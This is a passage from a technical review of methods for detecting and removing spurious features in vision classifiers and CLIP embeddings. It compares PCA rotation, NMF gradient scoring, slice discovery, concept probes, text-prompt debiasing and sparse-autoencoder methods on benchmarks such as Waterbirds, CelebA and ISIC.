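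Zhao and colleagues did not compare their method with an SAE. Their removal experiment used only the three embeddings in the table. For reconstruction, they compared their method with SpLiCE, which describes an embedding as a sparse mixture of word embeddings from a fixed vocabulary. They also ran no control that removed unrotated SVD components, so it is unclear how much of the 22.6 points is due to Varimax, and no control that removed the same number of concepts at random.

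Removing the background concepts on Waterbirds was not discovery either, because someone had to suspect the background first. To pick out those concepts, the group wrote captions that combined a type of bird with a type of background, then chose the concepts whose best-matching captions shared a background but named different birds. Still, the decomposition itself used no labels, and a person could look through 50 concepts in an afternoon but could not do the same with 49,152 latents.

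Defenders of SAEs can reply that even with rotation, PCA gives at most one direction per dimension, or 512 here. In practice the limit is tighter, because SVD discards everything outside the leading $k$ directions before Varimax is applied. If an artefact's variance is too small to place it among the leading 50, most of its signal is lost and rotation can't recover it. A larger $k$ keeps more of the artefact, but also more noise.

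The limit on how many directions PCA can find matters more for some image collections than for others. An auditor can fit PCA to the collection under audit, so PCA needs directions only for the features that vary within that collection. A set of skin photographs might vary in a few hundred important ways, whereas a large web collection surely varies in more. The Waterbirds dataset can't test this limit because its backgrounds are far too common.

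### Factorisation scored by the model's mistakes

Zhao and colleagues needed captions to decide which concepts were spurious. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier's mistakes instead, so it needs class labels but no names or labels for the spurious feature.

For the class "water bird", the method collects the images that the classifier gives that label, cuts them into patches and records the activations in the last layer before the output. NMF then splits these activations into concepts. One concept might be open sea and another the body of a bird.

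The next step uses two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a water bird that the classifier calls a land bird, typically because it is on land. A false positive is a land bird that the classifier calls a water bird, typically because it is on water. For each mistake, the method shifts the activations $a$ in the direction that would reduce the classification loss $L$, leaving the classifier itself unchanged:

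$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

It then checks which concepts have appeared or disappeared. To correct the water bird on land, the classifier "wants" more sea, and to correct the land bird on water it wants less. The concept for the bird's body should change less, because the false negative already has it and the false positive mostly lacks it. If $I_k(a)$ is 1 when concept $k$ is present and 0 otherwise, the score is

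$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{false neg.}}\big[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{false pos.}}\big[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\big]\Big)$$

A concept that appears in every corrected false negative and disappears from every corrected false positive scores 1. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55, a threshold they chose using datasets where they knew the spurious feature.

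On Waterbirds, with ten concepts per class, the method flagged 4.3 concepts on average. Removing them from the activations at test time raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it slightly, to 43.7%. The Varimax experiment lacked this random control, so this result is more convincing. An automatic labelling tool described the flagged patches with words such as "bamboo", "wave" and "sea". This is close to ideal for an auditor, who gets a handful of recognisable candidates without needing background labels.

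The CelebA results are less clear. Vitry and colleagues reused their Waterbirds settings to predict blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature, and worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal averaged 45.4% but varied so widely between runs that it is a weak control. The flagged concepts also correlated only weakly with gender, averaging 0.16 compared with 0.12 for the other concepts. On Waterbirds, the corresponding correlations with background were 0.39 and 0.15. They point out that signs of gender are spread over the face, in hair length, lips, eyebrows and make-up, so no single kind of patch captures them.

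Some flagged concepts may also not be spurious. A common one for the blond class shows blond hair, though the group thinks it may represent the hair's length or shape instead of its colour. But the score can't distinguish a spurious feature from a genuine one that is missing from the image. If a blond person wearing a hat is misclassified, the correction will add blond hair, just as it adds sea to a water bird on land.

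The method did worse on handwritten digits that Vitry and colleagues had coloured so that colour predicted the digit. Removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used for the audit. The researchers suspect that the colour concepts also carried information about the digits' shapes. The method raised few false alarms on a network trained on digits without the colour bias, flagging one or two of a possible 80 concepts on average, but removing those concepts also lowered worst-group accuracy. An auditor should therefore investigate a flagged concept before deleting it.

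The method also needs non-negative activations, which the group got by choosing a layer that ends in a ReLU, so it would not work unchanged on CLIP's final embeddings. The group tested only trained classifiers (two ResNets and a small network for the digits), not CLIP, and tried no decomposition other than NMF. The gradient score would work with any dictionary whose entries switch on and off, including an SAE's latents, so the results may be due to the score rather than to NMF.

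Factorising each class separately can also miss features that several classes share. Suppose a dataset has 100 equally large classes, and each class has ten features of its own that each appear in 5% of its images. A watermark appears in 2% of the images in half the classes. If each class gets ten concepts and they go to its most common features, none of them will represent the watermark. In the pooled data, the watermark is in 1% of images and each class-specific feature is in only 0.05%, so a single dictionary of 1,000 concepts would find the watermark first. Vitry and colleagues merge near-identical concepts from different classes, but only after the separate factorisations have found them. With two classes, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, the problem hardly arises.

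### Clustering the failures

Slice discovery looks for groups of images instead of directions. For example, classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays can rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. Such a classifier tends to miss collapsed lungs without drains, and these images are the slice an auditor would want to find. The auditor still has to work out what the images have in common, which here is the absence of a drain.

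Ordinary clustering ignores whether the model fails on an image. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, therefore cluster on three things at once: the image's CLIP embedding $z_i$, its true label $y_i$ and the classifier's prediction $\hat{y}_i$. Their mixture model assumes that each image belongs to one slice $S_j$, and it maximises

$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

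Domino models the embeddings within a slice as normally distributed and gives the labels and predictions fixed probabilities. When $\gamma$ is zero, this is ordinary clustering of embeddings. As $\gamma$ grows, the model gives more weight to grouping images on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake. Domino fits 25 slices and returns those where the predictions differ most from the labels. To describe a slice, it subtracts the average embedding of the slice's main class from the slice's average embedding and finds the phrase whose text embedding best matches the difference. Domino also uses PCA to shorten long embeddings to 128 numbers before clustering.

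Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained model and a known weak slice, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But for photographs with a spurious correlation, simply grouping the images by true and predicted class, without clustering, did better than Domino's mixture model. This makes sense when there is one spurious feature and two classes. Most land birds that a classifier mistakes for water birds will be on water, so listing those mistakes is enough to find the slice.

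Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, study harder cases, with several weak slices per class. They also worry that a large network may memorise its unusual training images, leaving no errors on them for a method to find. They therefore train a second model with a very strong penalty on large weights, which prevents it from memorising exceptions and makes it rely on the shortcut. On a version of NICO++ where 95% of the images in each setting belong to one class, the accuracy gap between training images that followed the correlation and those that broke it was 0.1 percentage points for a normally trained network and 23 points for the constrained model.

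FACTS then fits a separate mixture model for each class, using CLIP embeddings and the constrained model's full output scores. The metric is precision at 10. For each true slice, this is the fraction of the ten most typical images in the best-matching discovered slice that belong to the true slice. On this version of NICO++, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino 0.27. Both scored 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA.

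Most of the improvement comes from the output scores. FACTS reached 0.58 with these alone and 0.38 with CLIP embeddings alone. The dataset makes the output scores especially useful, because each of its six settings goes with one of six classes. An animal in the wrong setting therefore pushes the constrained model towards that setting's class, and the 30 possible pairings of true class and wrong class correspond to the 30 slices. Real spurious features may not match classes one to one. Precision at 10 is also a lenient measure, since it counts only the best match among possibly hundreds of slices (FACTS fits 36 per class), though FACTS sorts its slices by accuracy, which puts most of the relevant ones near the top.

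Because FACTS trains a second model, it can show that a dataset contains a shortcut that some model would learn, but an auditor still has to check whether the encoder being audited learned it.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) clusters only the misclassified images. It needs a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "black bill" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the predictions on the misclassified images, clusters the images by the model's scores for those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine membership. The table gives precision at 10 for concept bottleneck models whose two stages were trained together.

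| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | Spotlight | k-means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two handwritten digits) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Spotlight, an earlier method, searches the embedding space for regions where the classifier's loss is high. Konforti and colleagues suggest that it did badly because loss alone doesn't distinguish one kind of failure from another. K-means, which uses no information about failures, was hardly better. So if clustering is enough, it has to use labels and predictions as well as embeddings.

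CB-SLICE's lead over Domino is not evidence about unknown features, because the spurious feature was among the labelled concepts in all four datasets. On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues gave the concept bottleneck model labels for 112 features of the birds and four types of background. The method can still discover unexpected combinations of labelled concepts. In one Waterbirds slice, for instance, the model mistook land birds for water birds partly because it misjudged their size. About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" were water birds, so size was a shortcut as well. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, which suggests that the background alone did not cause the errors.

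Domino's score on Waterbirds differs between studies. Yenamandra and colleagues measured 1.0, but Konforti and colleagues measured 0.62 here and 0.53 on an ordinary network. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues used an automatic rule that gave Domino only four slices instead of its usual 25, and a small group can easily get lost in such large slices.

Another likely reason is that there were too few failures. Konforti and colleagues resampled their validation images to have the same correlation as the training images, as an auditor's images often would in practice. Only 44 of the 3,696 images showed water birds on land. The ordinary network classified 75% of these correctly, which left only 11 mistakes to find the slice from.

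A stronger correlation between bird type and background would leave even fewer mistakes to analyse. If every water bird in the audit images were on water and every land bird on land, the classifier could rely entirely on the background without making any mistakes because of it. Clustering failures would then find nothing, and Vitry and colleagues' gradient score would have no such mistakes to use either. PCA, NMF or an SAE could still list water among the features, but could not show that it was spurious. *The Spotlight*, the 2021 paper that introduced the failure-clustering method, warns that it can reveal a systematic error but not prove that a model has none. A general-purpose encoder such as CLIP has no failures to cluster until someone chooses a task and labels images for it.

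## The case for probes and text prompts when the feature can be named

Someone who already suspects a particular feature doesn't need a list of candidates. To check whether a skin-cancer model relies on rulers, they can label a few dozen photographs with rulers and a few dozen without, then fit a direction that separates them. With a model like CLIP, they can skip the labels and embed the phrase "a photo with a ruler". Both methods take far less work than training an SAE and searching its latents. They also target rulers directly, whereas an SAE may have no latent for rulers, or several that each respond to only some of them.

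An auditor with 100 labelled photographs of melanomas next to rulers can also count how many the model misses. A direction is then useful mainly for finding more examples and repairing the model.

Probes and text prompts require someone to suspect a feature first. But most papers that apply SAEs to spurious features report how well they remove a feature, and many of them start with its name or with labels for it. Probes and prompts can do the same task with the same information, so SAEs should be compared with them directly.

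### Directions from labelled images

Pahde and colleagues use concept activation vectors (CAVs) for the artefacts in their medical datasets. They record a layer's activations $a(x)$ for images with and without an artefact, keep each channel's maximum over the image, and train a linear support vector machine to separate the two sets. The classifier's weight vector $h$ is the direction, and each new image gets a score

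$$s(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

An annotator then looks through the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels and fits the direction again. This quickly finds examples that the original labels missed. Pahde and colleagues show examples from the top 1% of images not labelled as having rulers or pacemakers, and these examples do contain them.

CAVs generally ranked images better than the best single neuron. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, since directions from late layers could detect pacemakers and those from early layers could not. The group left testing SAE latents to future work.

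A direction that detects an artefact well may still be the wrong one to remove. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is the image's brightness $b$, plus 1 if there is a ruler, and the second is $b$. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first, which gives the direction $(1, -1)$ and detects every ruler. But adding a ruler changes only the first number, so the ruler's own direction is $(1, 0)$. Deleting the component along $(1, -1)$ moves a ruler image from $(b + 1,\ b)$ to $(b + 0.5,\ b + 0.5)$, which is the embedding of a ruler-free image that is brighter by 0.5.

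Pahde and colleagues discuss this problem and an alternative, the Pattern-CAV. For yes-or-no labels, it amounts to the difference between the two sets' average activations, which in this example is $(1, 0)$ if both sets are equally bright on average. They still prefer the support vector machine for detection.

The difference in averages has its own weakness, which is that it also picks up whatever else differs between the two sets. In one version of the ISIC skin data, coloured bandages appear beside 50% of benign lesions and 0.5% of malignant ones. If the two classes are equally large, 99% of the images with bandages are benign, compared with 33% of the rest. The difference in averages is then roughly

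$$r + 0.66\,(\mu_{\text{benign}} - \mu_{\text{malignant}})$$

where $r$ is the effect of the bandage and each $\mu$ is a class average without bandages. Removing this direction would remove part of the diagnosis as well. The remedy is to label equal numbers of images from each combination of class and artefact, but malignant lesions with bandages are exactly the images that are hard to find.

Removing an imprecise direction can reduce a model's accuracy. Pahde and colleagues added an artificial timestamp to some of the diseased images in an endoscopy dataset and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Accuracy on images without timestamps was 83% when they removed the timestamp direction from every image, and 97% when they removed it only from images that seemed to contain a timestamp.

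The selective version did less well on skin images with a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view. It scored 87% on clean images but only 60% when the group added the circle to images of every class. All the methods the group tried improved on the uncorrected model, so the direction helped but did not fix the problem.

### Directions from phrases

Text-based methods use words instead of labelled images. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, measured how close CLIP's class phrases are to phrases for the background. On Waterbirds, the phrase for land birds had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water. The phrase for water birds had a similarity of 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water, so the zero-shot classifier is biased towards the background before it processes any images.

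Their first remedy is a projection. If the columns of $A$ are the embeddings of the spurious phrases, the matrix

$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

deletes everything in a class phrase that lies along them. They change only the text embeddings, but since $P_0$ is symmetric, $\langle x, P_0 t\rangle = \langle P_0 x, t\rangle$. Deleting water from the class phrases therefore has the same effect on their dot products with an image as deleting it from the image.

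A few phrases are a noisy guide to a feature, so the method they recommend, Orth-Cali, adds a calibration step. It uses pairs of phrases $z_i, z_j$ that name the same class with different spurious features, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and looks for a matrix that brings each pair together:

$$\min_P\ \lVert P - P_0\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i - Pz_j\rVert^2$$

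where $S$ is the set of pairs. This has an exact solution, which shrinks each direction according to how much the pairs differ along it. On Waterbirds with the large CLIP model ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 45.3% without correction, 61.4% with the plain projection and 68.8% with calibration. On CelebA it was 72.8%, 71.1% and 76.1%. (The paper prints identical projection results for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds and a different model on CelebA, so the 61.4% may be a copying error.)

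For comparison, Chuang and colleagues cite a result for an ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's CelebA embeddings with hair-colour labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 28.3%, far below that of CLIP without this extra training. The classifier learned the shortcut from the class labels, which can't replace labels for the spurious feature.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method called Ideal Words. It is based on the finding that the embedding of a phrase is often close to a sum of parts, so that "a water bird on land" is roughly a general term, plus a term $u$ for the bird, plus a term $v$ for the background. If we average the phrases for water birds over all backgrounds, and do the same for land birds, both averages contain the same general and background terms. Subtracting one average from the other therefore leaves only $u_{\text{water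 bird}} - u_{\text{land bird}}$. But if the words "water bird" add some water to the embedding whatever the stated background, that association is part of $u_{\text{water bird}}$ and the method can't remove it.

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, move the images instead. Their method, TIE, embeds a phrase for each background and scales it to length one, giving $v_a$. It then shifts every image with background $a$ by the average amount that such images have along that direction:

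$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda_a v_a, \qquad \lambda_a = \mathbb{E}[h^\top v_a]$$

A shift moves only the group's centre and keeps the variation along $v_a$, which a projection would remove. Lu and colleagues prove that this shift is the best one in a simple model where the embedding has separate, normally distributed parts for the class, the spurious feature and noise.

TIE requires a background label for each image. A variant, TIE\*, infers the label from the background phrase closest to the image. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 78.8% for TIE and 61.6% for TIE\*. Naming the feature therefore worked less well than labelling it, even with a name as ordinary as "water background".

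The newest of these methods, DAT, uses both phrases and images (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*). It keeps a small set of reference images for each combination of class and background, 56 per combination for Waterbirds. If an image matches the phrase for a combination but lies far from its reference images, DAT lowers the score. It reached 83.3% on the same test. A variant, DAT\*, reached 79.8% using phrases to infer the backgrounds of the reference images, but it still needs class labels to sort those images by class.

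### Scanning a long list of phrases

All of these methods require the auditor to name the feature in advance. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular feature could try thousands of names instead, which is the best chance for text prompts to compete with SAEs at discovery.

One way to do this is SpLiCE, the word-based method that Zhao and colleagues compared with their rotated PCA. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues introduced it in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024). For an image embedding $a$ and a code $c$ over the vocabulary, *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) writes the problem as

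$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_c\ \lVert a - Dc\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$$

This objective is almost the same as an SAE's, but the dictionary $D$ is fixed. Its columns are CLIP's text embeddings of the vocabulary, so every entry has a name before anyone looks at an image.

The sparsity penalty makes the results easier to read than a list of similarities. A picture of a pond is close to "pond", "lake", "marsh" and "reeds", but its sparse code tends to use only one or two of these words and other words for the rest of the image. The auditor can average the codes separately for water birds and land birds, then look at the words that differ most. If "lake" is near the top, they have found the background without having labelled or suspected it. The vocabulary must include "lake", but a general list of English words would.

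Words for the birds themselves will also differ between the classes, so a person still has to decide which words on the list belong to the label. Testing 10,000 unrelated words at a 1% significance threshold will also produce about 100 false alarms by chance. This is manageable, and an auditor with thousands of SAE latents has the same problem.

The more serious limit is that the vocabulary has no entry for some features. Compression traces and camera settings can affect an encoder, but their effect on a picture is hard to describe, and CLIP's text encoder was probably never trained to match it to a caption. Other features can be described, such as "lettering in the upper right corner", but nobody would put that phrase in a general word list.

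Joseph and colleagues increased the activation of one SAE latent in CLIP and recorded which of 5,000 words became more likely. The top ten included "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor", but also "rings" and "mouse", and no single word became dominant as they increased the activation further. They think the word for what the latent represents was not on their list. A person might still work out what it represents from the images that activate it most.

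SAEs also have gaps. Joseph and colleagues tested a quarter of the latents in the last layer and found that they could strongly promote only about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for raw neurons. A word that no latent promotes may still be represented somewhere in the SAE. A text dictionary has a direction for every word on its list, though that direction may not match anything in the images.

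### DIAL, an SAE guided by phrases

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) provides the most direct test of SAEs against text methods. It introduces DIAL, which needs the names of the spurious features, such as "male" and "female" for CelebA, and DIAL+, which does not.

Both begin by choosing which images to correct. CLIP classifies each image zero-shot, and these predictions stand in for class labels. Each class's centre is the average embedding of its images or, in some settings, the embedding of the class phrase. An image becomes a candidate for correction if it lies closer to the centre of another class, or if its nearest neighbours mostly belong to another class. This might catch a water bird on land that CLIP labelled a land bird.

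DIAL then looks for latents that represent the named feature. It uses the phrase "a photo of a male" and its negation to sort the images into a set $P$ that seems to have the feature and a set $N$ that does not. Each latent $j$, with direction $f_j$ and activation $z_{i,j}$ on image $i$, gets the score

$$S_j = \left(\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} z_{i,j} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N} z_{i,j}\right)\times \cos(f_j, e_a)$$

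where $e_a$ is the text embedding of the feature. DIAL keeps the highest-scoring latents, in absolute value, until they account for a set fraction of the total.

The last step removes these latents' directions from the candidate images. DIAL gives more weight to directions close to the average of the set, drops those with the lowest weights, and builds an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the space that the rest span. The corrected embedding is

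$$e_{\text{clean}} = \hat{e} - \lambda\, QQ^\top \hat{e}$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. (Rescaling a direction doesn't change the space it spans, so the weights matter only because they decide which directions to drop.)

DIAL needs no image labels, but it depends on text throughout. It uses a phrase to sort the images, includes the phrase's embedding in the score, and searches for settings that make the corrected images equally close to the two opposing phrases. DIAL is better thought of as a text-prompt method that uses an SAE than as an alternative to text prompts.

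Yalavarthi and colleagues tested the two halves of the score separately. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.9% with only the difference in activations, about the same as with the full score, and 50.3% with only the text similarity. So the text similarity adds little to the score, but computing the difference in activations still requires a phrase to sort the images.

That half is also very close to something that needs no SAE. If we take every latent's direction, multiply it by the difference in activation and add up the results, we get

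$$\sum_j \left(\bar z_j^{P} - \bar z_j^{N}\right) f_j = \bar{\hat e}_P - \bar{\hat e}_N$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the average reconstructed embeddings of the two sets. Apart from reconstruction error, this is the Pattern-CAV you could compute from the original embeddings, using labels that come from phrases instead of people. The SAE adds a way to split this single direction into parts and remove several of them. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, which is to remove the single direction from the same candidate images.

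DIAL+ tries to discover spurious features without being given their names. The only words it needs are the names of the classes. For each image, it sets each latent to zero in turn and records which ones change CLIP's predicted class. It then counts how often each of these latents changes the prediction among the candidate images, and removes the most frequent.

### The results

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for zero-shot classification. The COVID-19 and ISIC columns use BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. The figures come from Yalavarthi and colleagues, except the CelebA figures for DAT, DAT\* and TIE\*, which come from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues.

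| Method | Information about the spurious feature | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | ISIC | COVID-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | None | 41.4 | 31.9 | 73.4 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| DIAL+ | None | 42.3 | 69.2 | 85.2 | 65.5 | 48.3 |
| DIAL | Names | 52.8 | 68.7 | 85.2 | 68.4 | 48.3 |
| Ideal Words | Names | 60.3 | 64.2 | 76.7 | 41.4 | 23.5 |
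| Orth-Cali | Names | 55.0 | 58.6 | 77.7 | 21.4 | 44.8 |
| TIE\* | Names | 61.2 | 61.6 | 82.0 | 61.1 | 50.2 |
| TIE | A label for each image | 71.4 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 65.9 | 52.2 |
| DAT\* | Names, plus reference images with class labels | 64.0 | 79.8 | 84.9 | – | 72.4 |
| DAT | Reference images labelled for class and feature | 75.1 | 83.3 | 84.9 | – | 65.2 |

On Waterbirds, the results depend on the size of the encoder. With ViT-L/14, DIAL+ uses no names and still beats every method that uses only names. With the smaller ViT-B/32, DIAL+ achieves almost nothing, and all three text methods beat both DIAL and DIAL+. (Zhao and colleagues' rotated PCA reached 60.7% with a ViT-B/32, though with different prompts.) Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture. That might explain DIAL's results but not those of DIAL+, which doesn't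 use a description.

Using labels for each image still beats DIAL+ on Waterbirds, by about 10 points on the larger model and 29 on the smaller one. This is stronger evidence for probes than for text prompts.

SAEs do better on CelebA and ISIC. On CelebA, DIAL and DIAL+ score slightly higher than every other method, including TIE, which uses labels. They lead TIE and DAT by less than a point, though, so it is fairer to call them even. On ISIC, DIAL beats TIE by 2.5 points and Ideal Words by 27. Orth-Cali halves the uncorrected accuracy there, so editing the class phrases seems risky when the classes are medical terms.

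The COVID-19 column deserves little weight. DIAL's improvement from 44.83% to 48.28% is probably one or two images, since those percentages match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29, or 26 and 28 out of 58. DAT\* also beats DAT on this dataset despite having less information, which is another sign of noise.

Candidate selection makes the SAE's contribution harder to judge. When Yalavarthi and colleagues corrected every image instead of only the candidates, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 fell from 69.2% to 51.6%, below all three text methods that use only names. Choosing the candidates requires no SAE, so Orth-Cali or TIE\* could use the same step. Until someone tries this, we can't tell how much of DIAL+'s lead on the larger model comes from its dictionary.

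The second is the choice of SAE. The main results use a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The group also ran DIAL with two other designs:

| SAE used in DIAL | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | ISIC | COVID-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matryoshka | 68.7 | 68.4 | 48.3 |
| JumpReLU | 56.0 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| BatchTopK | 41.5 | 58.7 | 20.7 |

With either of the other SAE designs, DIAL does worse than Ideal Words on Waterbirds and worse than no correction on COVID-19. An auditor with no labels for the spurious feature would have little way of knowing which SAE to use. Training an SAE on the Waterbirds images gave 49.3%.

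Text methods have a similar problem, since their results can depend on wording. Orth-Cali scored 68.8% on Waterbirds in the original paper and 58.6% here, both with a ViT-L/14, though the uncorrected scores also differed by 13 points. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that averaging several descriptions of each background raised DAT\* from 64.0% to 74.7% on ViT-B/32. Still, rewording a phrase is much faster than training another SAE.

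### Choosing latents with labels

Some SAE methods use labels for the spurious feature and so compete with probes directly. The two- to three-point gains that Joseph and colleagues got by zeroing latents came from a strict rule for setting the threshold. Under a looser rule, which let other groups lose up to four points of accuracy, worst-group accuracy at the best layers rose by about nine points on CelebA, to 86.7%, and by 14 on Waterbirds, to 36.6%. The same rule applied to CLIP's neurons gave at most 80.6% on CelebA and no gain on Waterbirds. Zeroing random latents barely changed the results, so the choice of latents mattered.

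The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 people, so the looser rule corrected about 16 more of them and the strict rule about six more. Both rules used labels twice, first to choose the latents and then to set the threshold based on accuracy in each group. Joseph and colleagues could have used the same labels to fit a concept activation vector (CAV) and remove it, but they did not try this.

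They did compare SAEs with Defense-Prefix, an earlier text-based repair for pictures with misleading words written on them. Defense-Prefix learns a token to insert before the class name in the prompt. To find the relevant SAE latents, they pasted words onto ImageNet photographs and looked for latents that became more active. They then zeroed 495 of the 49,152 latents.

| Repair | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
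| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| SAE latents | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The columns are three collections of such pictures. The SAE does about as well as the learned prompt on two of them and worse on the third, where using both works best. The two methods can be combined because the SAE changes the image side and the prompt changes the text side.

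Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, ask how many labels such a method needs. They trained an SAE on the last layer before the output in ordinary classifiers (AlexNet and ResNet-50), then calculated each latent's correlation with the presence of the shortcut in a small labelled set. They zeroed the 1% of latents with the highest correlations and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged classifier.

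They compared this with two methods that use the labels for retraining. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final linear layer on balanced groups, which makes it a kind of probe for the class, and SUBG trains on groups of equal size. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images in each of the four groups. For retraining, it includes only the better of the two methods.

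| Dataset and network | No correction | SAE, 25 | Retraining, 25 | SAE, 200 | Retraining, 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 27.7% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 72.1% |

With 25 labels per group, the SAE beat retraining in three of the four cases, by a very large margin on ISIC with ResNet-50. With 200, retraining matched the SAE on ResNet-50 and did much better on AlexNet. The test set has only 100 images per group, so gaps of a few points mean little. In most cases the SAE also worked about as well when the labelled images all came from one class, which would be useful in medicine, where some combinations of class and feature are very rare.

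This is the best evidence here that an SAE can be worth having even when the feature can be named. It makes sense that choosing among ready-made latents needs fewer labels than fitting a new classifier. But estimating a difference in averages also takes few labels, and neither Ahsan and colleagues nor Joseph and colleagues tried removing one. In direct comparisons on language models, probes have usually outperformed SAE latents.

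### Removal as evidence of discovery

A gain in worst-group accuracy does not prove that a method found the spurious feature. For DIAL+, such a gain is almost the only evidence, because Yalavarthi and colleagues report no measure of whether the latents it removed respond to backgrounds, gender or coloured patches.

The gain could come from a change in the classifier's decision threshold rather than from less reliance on the background. For example, suppose a classifier's score for "water bird" is 1 for water birds and −1 for land birds, plus 0.5 if the background is water or minus 0.5 if it is land, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If it labels an image "water bird" when the score is above 1, it gets only 31% of water birds on land right, because their average score is 0.5, but 93% of land birds on water. Lowering the threshold to 0 brings both groups to 69%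 and more than doubles worst-group accuracy, although the background still affects the score as much as before.

This example is meant to resemble DIAL+'s improvement from 31.9% to 69.2%, but it doesn't show that the improvement came about this way. Still, removing a direction can act like changing the threshold. If most images have a similar amount of some direction, and the two class phrases differ along it, deleting it shifts nearly every image towards the same class. A simple control would be to add a constant to one class's score and measure how much that alone raises worst-group accuracy. None of the three SAE studies reports this control. Joseph and colleagues did test removing random latents, but that doesn't rule out a threshold effect, since random latents are unlikely to shift images consistently towards one class.

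Ahsan and colleagues also found that accuracy rose sharply as they zeroed the first few latents, then stayed about the same until they had zeroed over 70% of them. They take this as a sign that shortcut features and genuine ones are well separated, and it does make the method easy to use. But it is also a reason for caution, because zeroing a set of latents that contains the shortcut and little else can give the same accuracy as zeroing most of the dictionary. An auditor who had only the accuracy could not tell the two sets apart, let alone name the feature.

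A method can also improve accuracy on the worst group while removing genuine features. DIAL+ looks for latents that often change the predicted class in doubtful images, and a latent for webbed feet could do that as easily as one for water. Joseph and colleagues give better evidence of what their latents represent. They used labels to choose the latents, and they show the images that activate them most strongly, which contain blond hair or land and water backgrounds.

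A failed removal is just as hard to interpret. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, DIAL+ left average accuracy unchanged at 68.48% and raised worst-group accuracy by less than a point. TIE, which was given the background of each image, raised worst-group accuracy on the same encoder by 30 points. An auditor who saw only the DIAL+ result could wrongly conclude that the encoder had no serious spurious feature.

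## Do sparse features match visual concepts better than PCA and clustering?

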